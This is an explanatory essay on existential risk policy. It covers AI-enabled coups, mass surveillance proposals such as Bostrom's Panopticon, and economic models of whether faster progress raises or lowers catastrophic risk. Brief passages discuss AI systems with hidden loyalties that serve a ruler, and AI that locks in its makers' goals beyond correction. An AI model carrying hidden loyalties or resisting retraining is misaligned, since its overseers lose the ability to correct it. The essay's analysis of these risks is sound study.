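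A government that watches its citizens closely still needs officials who will order force against them and soldiers who will use it. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew about the march in advance and the authorities had thousands of armed men ready, but they did not order an attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 2024, Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, whose government also watched its citizens closely, fled after army commanders decided not to fire on protesters. That December, Syria's government, which had several feared intelligence services, collapsed in less than two weeks as its soldiers stopped fighting.

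Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a leader who now needs thousands of soldiers and officials rely on only a few people who control loyal machines. Suppose a massacre requires 20 commanders, each with an independent 90 percent chance of obeying. The probability that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If machines reduce the number of commanders to three, the probability rises to about 73 percent. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions are not independent, and these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

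Bostrom discusses an extreme version in a note to his 2019 paper. A ruler who killed much of his own population today would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. Centralized AI police could suppress the revolts, and robots could replace the workers. But Bostrom adds that such a ruler would have less reason to kill, because the police would keep him in power anyway and the robots would make it cheap to give everyone a good standard of living.

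No government has yet replaced its army in this way. Machines also need to be designed, repaired and powered, so the people who do this work would gain some of the power that soldiers have now. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to check them for hidden loyalties. These safeguards would work only while the ruler couldn't retrain or replace the systems.

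**Surviving a change of leader.** Caplan thinks better surveillance of ordinary citizens would do little to prolong a regime, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid after Stalin. The greater danger to the regime came from secret doubters in the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day let a ruling party exclude such people, and drugs or genetic engineering might make people docile. Medicine that kept a dictator healthy indefinitely would postpone succession.

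Reliable tests of loyalty don't exist yet. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A lie detector set to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag nearly 1,600 loyal employees. A democratic government could hardly dismiss everyone flagged, but Stalin might have done so. Even a poor test could therefore help a tyrant, although arbitrary purges would give loyal officials a reason to turn against him.

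AI might solve the succession problem more completely. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for a very long time. Software doesn't age, and its operators could keep many copies and correct any that changed. Preserving goals this way would require AI that could run a state and would reliably keep the goals its makers gave it.

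### The High-tech Panopticon

The same control over people that could make tyranny permanent might also stop individuals from causing mass destruction. If a very destructive weapon became easy to make, threats of punishment would not deter people willing to use it whatever happened to them, so the police would have to stop every attack before it happened.

Bostrom imagines doing this with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the recording. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may take the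 tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI supervise the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government could abuse such a system.

He calculates that monitoring everyone on earth would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion, out of a current world output of roughly $120 trillion. He doesn't predict that the cost will fall to $140, but he thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself at that price by reducing ordinary crime.

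False alarms would not necessarily make worldwide surveillance impractical. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would have to check about 820,000 people daily. At ten minutes each, this would take some 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, the checks would take 1.7 million officers. Catching every attacker would be harder, because the system would have to recognize preparations for an attack that nobody had tried before.

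Bostrom claims that extremely effective policing may be necessary if a technology makes mass destruction easy, and that this is a reason to develop the capacity for such policing. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. He doesn't recommend building the Panopticon, and he leaves open whether its advantages outweigh its disadvantages. He says little about the disadvantages because he considers them well known. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city, and doesn't support policing opinions.

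Bostrom questions whether governments could wait for a clear danger before building a surveillance system. A blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result, leaving only hours or days to react, whereas a reliable system would take years to build. A government could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests requiring several independent groups to consent before the system operates, and showing officials only the information they need.

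### Whether such a state would be the greater danger

Critics reply that a state with this much power would be the most dangerous thing in the world. To prevent attacks forever, it would have to stay in power, and it could easily come to treat opposition as a threat to everyone's safety. It would want nuclear weapons and advanced AI for its own use, and it might suppress inventions that threatened its position, including defenses against the next dangerous technology. A small group that captured the state could serve its own interests, and people would have no other country to escape to.

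Caplan adds that totalitarian governments are bad at noticing disasters, because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But these governments can act very effectively once their leaders take a danger seriously, as the rapid Soviet atomic bomb program showed.

Some critics also think surveillance is unnecessary because cheap vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered disease. This is a good reason not to assume that every dangerous technology requires mass surveillance, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's hardest cases, in which the available defenses have already failed. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely those cases are.

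A simple inequality shows what would have to be true. Let *v* be the chance that a technology appears which would let individuals devastate civilization and which milder measures could not stop. Let *f* be the share of those disasters that surveillance would prevent, and *t* the chance of lasting totalitarianism that it would add. If the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance reduces the total danger only when

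*v* × *f* > *t*

For the right-hand side, Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1 percent if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25 percent if it falls to one. On these figures, uniting the world under one government would add about 25 percentage points to the risk. If surveillance stopped 80 percent of disasters, *v* would have to exceed 31 percent over the same thousand years to justify unification. A thousand years of tyranny also seems worse than Bostrom's minimum for devastation, which would raise the required *v* further.

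These numbers are guesses, as Caplan admits. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a highly simplified estimate of below 1 percent for the danger as a whole. Caplan's 25 percent applies to a single world government, and separate national surveillance systems might add much less. Bostrom thinks preventing a danger such as an easily made pandemic germ would require every country to take part, but strong international agreements might achieve that without abolishing countries.

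Caplan and Bostrom also disagree about how a world government might arise. As Caplan reports, Bostrom suggested in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) that a country or group of countries with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could subdue the others. Caplan thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that to happen. The estimate that Chinese AI developers are six to seven months behind American ones supports Caplan's view for now, though even a short lead could be decisive if progress sped up greatly.

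Caplan concludes from the history of totalitarianism that "moderation and inaction are underrated", though he accepts a small risk of tyranny if humanity would otherwise be doomed. Bostrom replies that refusing to prepare could make tyranny more likely, since a frightened government might build something worse in a hurry. There is some precedent in the United States, which passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and kept some of its expanded surveillance powers until 2020. Bostrom expects that if several cities were lost, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

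### Letting citizens watch the watchers

The physicist and novelist David Brin proposed a different answer in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He describes two cities with cameras on every street and very little crime. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters, and many private indoor spaces have no cameras. Brin expected governments and the rich to get cameras whatever the law said, so he thought ordinary people would be safer if they could watch the powerful in return.

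The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal access to information doesn't make people equal. A police officer who sees your identity card can arrest you, but seeing the officer's card gives you no similar power. Brin's proposal therefore depends on courts, newspapers and elections that can act on what citizens see. It would help a free country stay free, but could do much less for people already living under a dictator.

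Evidence on filming the police is mixed. A bystander's video of George Floyd's death in 2020 contradicted the initial police statement and helped convict the officer who killed him. But when researchers randomly assigned body cameras among 2,224 police officers in Washington, D.C., they found no clear effect on the use of force or on complaints. The police controlled that footage, so the trial did not test Brin's version, in which the public can watch.

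Full transparency also conflicts with the purpose of the Panopticon, because would-be attackers could watch skilled researchers at work in biological laboratories and learn some of the tacit knowledge they lack. Bostrom mentions a partial alternative, in which the system anonymizes suspicious recordings and sends each one to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities receive the full recording only if at least ten citizens think it deserves investigation. This would make it harder to use the system secretly against political opponents, but the citizens would see only the recordings the software selected, so someone independent would still have to inspect it.

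## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk

Research has given people nuclear weapons, but it has also given them vaccines and substitutes for CFCs. If all research sped up together, the dangers and the protections would both arrive sooner. Several economists have tried to work out whether that would make humanity more or less likely to survive.

### Hazard rates and survival

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative risk, which is the integral in this formula for the probability of survival:

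S = exp(−∫δ dt)

If the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for a century, the cumulative risk is 0.1 and the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. Cumulative risk can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. A cumulative risk of 2 leaves a 13.5 percent chance of survival.

Even a small hazard rate will eventually end civilization if it never falls. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, civilization has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. If the rate starts at 0.1 percent but halves every century, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 87 percent. Long-term survival therefore depends on whether the hazard rate falls toward zero quickly enough.

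State risk is the risk people face for as long as a given level of technology lasts. Nuclear war is an example, because each year with large arsenals is another chance for a war to start. Transition risk comes from the act of developing something new. An example is the supposed risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the air. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risk "step risk".

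### Moving faster along the same path

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a model of existential catastrophe to argue that people who want humanity to survive should usually want faster technological progress. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm.

They start with state risk alone. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*, a single number that stands for everything people can do, including detecting diseases as well as engineering them. Technology always passes through the same levels in the same order, and only the speed can change. Instead of adding up the risk year by year, they add it up level by level:

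∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

Here d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend at that level, and faster progress shortens that time. This table uses invented numbers and assumes that the danger is negligible after the last stage.

| Stage | Hazard rate per year | Risk added in 50 years | Risk added in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
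| Present technology | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Dangerous new technology | 0.4% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Better defenses | 0.05% | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Total | | 0.275 | 0.1375 |
| Chance of survival | | 76% | 87% |

People in the faster version would leave the dangerous stage sooner. While living through it, they might still think speeding up was a mistake, because the hazard rate would quadruple after 25 years instead of 50.

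If the cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain either way. A permanent acceleration might make survival possible. For example, if the hazard rate is 1/*A*, where *A* is the level of technology, the cumulative risk grows without limit when *A* grows in proportion to time but stays finite when *A* grows with the square of time. In this model, faster progress along the same path can never raise the cumulative risk.

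Permanent stagnation is the worst choice, because it holds the hazard rate above zero forever. Going back to an earlier level of technology wouldn't help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924, when the hazard rate may have been much lower. People would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

This conclusion depends on stagnation lasting forever. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, two centuries of stagnation would leave an 82 percent chance of survival, and a ten-year pause would add only about one percentage point of risk. Without human-made risks, humanity might last a very long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year.

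They also admit that nothing in this simple model shows that the hazard rate will ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up for the sake of survival relies on what they call a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

### Why a richer society might become safer

To give a reason for the reversal, they add an imaginary government that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. In this version *A* is the most that people could consume, and *x*, between 0 and 1, is the share that they do consume. The rest pays for protection such as pandemic detection, or is lost because the government bans risky products. The hazard rate is

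δ = δ̄ · *A*^α · *x*^β

The constant δ̄ scales the hazard rate. The exponent α is above zero, so advances in technology make the world more dangerous if policy doesn't change. If α is 1, doubling *A* doubles the hazard rate. The exponent β measures how effectively sacrifices reduce the hazard rate. If β is 2, halving *x* cuts the hazard rate to a quarter.

They assume that β is larger than α. Suppose technology doubles but people go on consuming the same amount, so that *x* halves. With α at 1 and β at 2, the hazard rate also halves. A growing society can therefore always become safer without consuming less. If β were smaller than α, no tolerable cut in consumption would be enough, and catastrophe would be certain whatever the speed of growth.

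The government maximizes people's expected well-being and gives less weight to the future than to the present. While people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable to them, so the government gives up none of it for safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people grow richer, giving up consumption hurts them less and they have a better future to lose, so the government spends heavily on safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The economist Simon Kuznets proposed a similar curve for inequality, and others later applied the idea to pollution.

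Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling it never reaches. With γ at 1.5, for example, the ceiling is 2. Well-being is 0 at a consumption level of 1 (where life is barely worth living), 1 at a level of 4, 1.5 at 16 and 1.75 at 64.

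Once the government has started making sacrifices, it keeps two things in balance. One is the gain from consuming 1 percent more, which is proportional to *C*^(1−γ), where *C* is consumption. The other is the harm from a proportionally higher hazard rate, which is proportional to δ × *v*, where *v* is the value of civilization's future. So

δ is proportional to *C*^(1−γ) / *v*

- If γ is above 1, *C*^(1−γ) shrinks as people get richer, while *v* levels off because well-being has a ceiling. The hazard rate falls exponentially, the cumulative risk is finite, and civilization has a chance of lasting.
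- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/*t*. This is too slow, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.
- If γ is below 1, *v* grows as fast as *C*^(1−γ). The hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero, and catastrophe is certain in the end.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from earlier economic research. Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and uses 2 percent yearly growth in technology, with α at 1 and β at 2. They choose the remaining parameters so that the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The simulated hazard rate keeps rising for about another 25 years and then declines.

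In this simulation, civilization has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onward. A sudden leap that put technology ten years ahead would remove ten years of risk, which would lower cumulative risk by about 0.011 and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a small gain for such a large leap, given that the chance of not surviving is about 35 percent.

The simulated government also makes far greater sacrifices than any real government has tried. Under the model's formulas, long-run consumption grows only 0.8 percent a year while technology grows 2 percent. After a century, people would consume about 30 percent of what they could have if the share of resources devoted to consumption had stayed at its starting level. By comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential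 risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They think this greatly understates the real effort, since regulation also has costs and many safety measures serve several purposes.

With the simulation's values, survival is possible only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. Growth by the same absolute amount each year, even if it never stopped, would lead to certain catastrophe, although the catastrophe would take a very long time to arrive.

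### When the danger lies in the next experiment

The argument for speed is much weaker for transition risk. In 2016 the Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled this kind of danger as Russian roulette, in which each new technology is another pull of the trigger. Suppose humanity has 100 dangerous experiments ahead of it, each with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, whether researchers do one a year or ten, and it improves only if they skip some.

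Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend their formula to cover such cases by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time that any stretch of progress takes, so the total effect depends on how much the yearly danger increases:

| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Total risk over the same progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | unchanged | half |
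| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 (Russian roulette) | 2 times | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

A value of ζ above 1 would make sense if researchers normally learn from one experiment before starting the next, or if inspectors can't keep up with several at once. A value below 1 would make sense if experiments share the same protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's January 2025 slides give an advanced virology laboratory and an AI with unknown but immediate effects as examples of transition risk, but nobody has measured ζ for either.

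Good policy can make faster progress safer even when ζ is above 1, because the government takes more precautions when the danger at one time is greater. Once sacrifices are under way, a brief acceleration lowers the cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Before sacrifices begin, the limit is 1. In the simulation, the present falls in this earlier period, so the lower limit would apply today.

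The higher limit also depends on precautions that protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are working, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They describe this part of their work as limited and conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

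### The December 2025 revision

The world has both kinds of risk, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) restated their conclusion in a revision dated December 23. They now say the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. They criticize earlier research for treating stagnation as perfectly safe, which it can't be if any risky technology already exists.

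A simple version shows why there can be a best speed. Let *u* be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. State risk adds *s* per year, and transition risk adds *k* × *u*² per year, which corresponds to ζ at 2. Because each unit of progress takes 1/*u* years, the risk per unit of progress is

*s*/*u* + *k* × *u*

The total risk is smallest when *u* is the square root of *s*/*k*. If state risk is 0.1 percent a year and transition risk at today's speed is also 0.1 percent, today's speed is safest. If transition risk is 0.4 percent, half today's speed is safest, and if it is 0.025 percent, double today's speed is. These numbers are invented. To know whether the world is moving too fast, somebody would have to estimate both kinds of risk and how each depends on speed.

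The revised claim is therefore a good argument against stopping all progress forever, but it doesn't show that progress should go faster than it does now. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, goes further and concludes from the paper that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Yet it also quotes a passage saying that faster growth raises transition risk when the danger increases more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, and that this can make the safest growth rate finite, which means that progress can be too fast.

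### Protection that does not speed up

The argument for speed also assumes that every influence on risk accelerates together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protection improves at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. The hazard rate is *A* × *x*, where *x* falls as 1/(1 + *t*)². For example, *x* might represent laws and institutions that take time to develop.

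If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + *t*)^(−1.5). The cumulative risk over all time is 2, which leaves a 13.5 percent chance of survival. If technology speeds up so that *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + *t*)^(−0.5). The cumulative risk is then infinite, so the chance of survival falls to zero.

Clancy's philanthropist, whose grants speed up science, might bring forward dangerous biology without bringing forward the defenses against it. AI companies may be on their way to systems that could defend people against engineered diseases, but they work mostly outside the institutions that the grants improve. Without the grants, those defenses might arrive before the dangerous biology.

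How often this happens is an empirical question. Vaccines depend on the same biology as engineered viruses, so faster research would probably help vaccine development too. But treaties have to be negotiated, and the thirteen years between the warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol would not have been much shorter if chemists had worked faster. Speeding up research in general is therefore most dangerous where protection is mainly political.

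### When governments choose badly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a government that weighs costs and benefits correctly, though it doesn't have to care much about distant generations. Real governments often weigh them badly, especially when most of the harm falls on other countries. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by conventional cost-benefit standards.

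In the simulation, the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent and rises with technology. If the government never gives anything up, civilization has a 73 percent chance of surviving the next century with 2 percent growth, but only a 26 percent chance with 4 percent growth. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases, so comparing only whether it ever happens would miss a large difference for people alive today.

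Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilization's expected life in cases like this. But they argue that slowing down makes people safer only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. A government that acts twenty years too late still achieves most of the eventual decline in risk, if civilization survives the delay.

In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports their finding that people who face a higher risk become more impatient and invest less in reducing it. This could happen because a risk of extinction makes future benefits less certain. Someone who discounts the future at 2 percent a year values a benefit 50 years away at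 37 percent of its full worth, and an additional 1 percent yearly chance of extinction lowers that to 22 percent. A safety project that takes decades to produce benefits then looks less worthwhile, even though the higher risk makes it more necessary.

### Thorstad's objection

Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a short period of high danger before a safe future. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2022 that they had mostly asserted this without defending it strongly. The belief matters because preventing a catastrophe this century achieves much less if another is almost certain to follow.

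Thorstad considered an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner the best argument for the time of perils, but did not accept it. According to *Summary*, a forum post that condenses his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's model made consumption the source of the danger, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Consuming less does not remove existing knowledge, such as how to make a virus. Aschenbrenner had warned in the 2020 draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grew strongly with the size of the economy and research soon ran into diminishing returns.

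Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their new model is robust to this criticism. In its formula, technology raises the hazard rate through *A*^α even if consumption stays the same, so they have answered the objection as Thorstad stated it.

But the model's optimistic result still depends on the assumption that β is larger than α, so that giving up consumption reduces danger faster than technology increases it. This is plausible for pandemics, where money can buy monitoring, vaccines and clean indoor air. It is less obviously true for a weapon that one person could make and nobody could defend against, such as Bostrom's "easy nukes". The model shows how a time of perils could end, but Thorstad can still fairly ask for evidence that it will.

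### What a year of science is worth

Clancy takes a more empirical approach, comparing the benefits of ordinary science with the additional deaths it might cause by making engineered diseases possible. He mainly compares the world as it is with one that stops science for a year. In his preferred model, a dollar of science spending does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, so the harm would have to be large to outweigh the benefits.

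He introduces the calculation with a parent who can delay science by a year. The child will be born just as dangerous biology becomes available, after which everyone has an additional yearly chance *d* of dying from it. A year's delay spares the child one year of this danger, and an early death would also mean that the grandchild was never born, so the danger costs 2 × *d* lifetimes. But a year of science would also have raised the grandchild's lifetime well-being by about 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through better health. The costs and benefits are equal when

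*d* = (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 ≈ 0.2%

Clancy's full model includes population growth, long delays between discoveries and their effects, and a yearly chance that past trends stop being a useful guide. It lowers the break-even point to roughly 0.15 percent a year, or 0.12 percent in the version he prefers. With 8 billion people, 0.15 percent is 12 million deaths a year. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, so the harms of science would exceed its benefits only if it caused a permanent disaster somewhat worse than COVID.

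He bases his estimate of the actual danger on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its organizers recruited 170 people, about half of them experts on particular risks and half "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants answered 59 questions, debated them first in separate groups of experts and superforecasters and then in mixed groups, and could revise their answers after each stage. The table gives their median final estimates of the probability that a disease kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years.

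| Kind of disease | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Genetically engineered | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

From these and other answers, Clancy estimates that engineered diseases would add 0.002 percent to yearly mortality if the superforecasters are right and 0.04 percent if the experts are. Even the higher figure is only a third of his preferred break-even point. If extinction were impossible, both groups' forecasts would support faster science.

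The groups differ much more on extinction, where the experts' yearly estimate is 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, one version of the model implies that anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of the world's present well-being should oppose faster science. By proportion, the superforecasters' figures would raise that threshold to at least 14,000 years. Under either forecast, someone who hopes that humanity will flourish for millions of years might therefore oppose acceleration, while someone who cares mainly about the next few generations might support it. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters.

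It is hard to know how far to trust these forecasts. Only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity. The organizers planned to pay for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 but could not do so for 2100, and on some questions they rewarded people for guessing what others would say. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT, so the participants had seen little of the AI that might now help people with biology. Clancy still considers these the best forecasts available, and he may be right, but the participants debated the question for dozens of hours and still disagreed by a factor of 140, which is mostly evidence of how little anyone knows about it.

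Clancy's result for people who value the distant future seems to contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, mainly because they make different assumptions about what a delay does. In Clancy's basic model, the dangerous period never ends once it begins, so starting it a year later avoids a year of danger. If science also ends the period by producing better defenses, a year's delay postpones the end too, and the total danger stays about the same. Clancy accepts that this possibility could justify speeding up science.

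The tournament's forecasts slightly support the idea that the period of higher risk will end. The experts' forecasts imply a 0.35 percent yearly chance of a large engineered pandemic between 2030 and 2050, and a 0.05 percent chance afterward. The superforecasters' figure falls only from 0.06 to 0.05 percent. Clancy calls such differences weak evidence, because most are much smaller than the disagreement within each group.

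### Wealth against extinction from AI

In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), the economist Jones asks how large a risk people should accept in exchange for the wealth that AI might bring. According to a summary in Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, he concludes that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic benefits alone, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction.

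The reason is again that well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If present well-being is *w* and the ceiling is *m*, people should risk extinction for unlimited wealth only when the chance of extinction is below 1 − *w*/*m*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a year of life today is worth about four times a year's consumption, and this limit can be calculated from that value.

| γ | Largest acceptable chance of extinction |
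|---|---|
| 1 | Anything short of certainty, because there is no ceiling |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 11% |

These limits are too generous for any real decision, because AI would bring finite wealth and ordinary growth would provide some of it anyway. They also leave out the people who would never be born. Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens lives, because extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction destroys and lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

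Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even more cautious conclusion about AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. They find that a government acting for humanity's benefit would pay large amounts to reduce a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI if it could not remove the risk entirely. That preference reverses only if well-being can grow without limit, and even then the government would pay a great deal for safety.

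A γ above 1 therefore supports two compatible conclusions. A rich society is willing to pay for safety, which is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner favor growth. Additional wealth is also a poor reason to risk extinction, which is why Growiec and Prettner might give up a particular technology. Their advice conflicts only if AI is needed to escape other dangers. A government that refused AI would still face nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and AI that greatly reduced those dangers would be worth more risk than AI that only made people richer.

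*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to the speed of AI development. It uses the illustrative scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or a cumulative risk of about 1.39, and treats half of that cumulative risk as state risk. If developers went half as fast but learned nothing more about safety, the state risk would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5 percent. At double speed, the chance would fall to about 65 percent. Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time to make AI safer.

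How much a delay helps depends on how quickly safety research works, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a rule that caps the monthly risk and limits the delay to twelve months. In the paper's scenario, the most advanced AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 months with all of a company's computing power. Development may last at most 30 months, so the company cannot meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

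Gan finds that companies could do well by putting all their computing power into safety research first and developing the AI afterward. Because computing power keeps growing, a company that starts development a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow the original schedule, and can use much of the rest for safety. In one such plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, even at the lowest productivity at which both of the plan's promises hold.

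Delay can also be useful because people learn about a technology while they wait. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that cares less about public harm than the government does and can't undo an expansion. People learn partly by using the technology more widely and partly by watching it over time, since some side effects take years to appear however widely it is used. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when the government doesn't know what the company knows or wants, it gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the technology can grow and revising the cap as evidence arrives. The government can raise the cap if early evidence is good, whereas a permanent ban would prevent anyone from learning through use.

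## Choosing which research comes first

If funders could tell dangerous discoveries from protective ones in advance, they could pay for the protective ones first. Bostrom proposed this approach in 2002 as the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of existential catastrophe, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies.

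### Why the order matters

Bostrom argues that even if people will eventually build everything they can, it still matters whether a defense arrives before or after the threat. The principle therefore doesn't require stopping a feasible technology forever, which many people doubt anyone can do.

Suppose that a new technology creates a 0.5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe until somebody develops a defense. If the defense comes ten years after the threat, the chance of catastrophe over that gap is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9 percent. If it comes six years after, the chance is 3.0 percent. People could cut the gap from ten years to six by delaying the threat or speeding up the defense, and both technologies would still arrive. Doubling the speed of all research would also shorten the gap, to five years, but only if research is what holds the defense back.

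The date of an invention also determines the conditions in which it arrives. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission nine months before war broke out in Europe. Had they discovered it ten years earlier or later, governments would have learned of it in peacetime. Bostrom adds that if civilization is gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions, it is safer for the worst of them to come later.

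Cotton-Barratt's Oxford lecture notes, *Differential progress and information hazards*, treat progress as movement across a map with several dimensions, such as technology and coordination. Each point on the map has its own level of risk, so the total risk depends on the route as well as the speed. He thinks it is plausible that the route matters more than the speed and that people can influence it more, but he lists whether they can as an open question. He also notes that it is usually easier to speed up a line of research than to slow one down. In the example above, the four years would therefore more likely come from funding the defense.

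Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues, including Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg, developed the principle in the 2022 paper *Differential Technology Development*. They examined how one technology changes the risk from another and sorted the helpful effects into three groups. The examples in this table are only illustrations.

| Kind of technology | How it lowers the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Makes the risky technology itself less dangerous | A DNA synthesizer that refuses to make dangerous sequences |
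| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | Vaccines, clean indoor air |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit in a less risky way | Solar power in place of coal |

Substitutes are a useful addition to Bostrom's version because nobody has to give up the benefit. Countries quickly stopped using CFCs once other chemicals could keep food cold. Sandbrink and colleagues want governments and funders to consider how technologies interact when deciding what to support, instead of judging each one alone.

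Bostrom accepts that the principle offers no solution on its own if destruction still has the advantage after both the destructive and defensive technologies are fully developed. Delay would then only postpone the dangerous period, though he thinks even that would be worth something.

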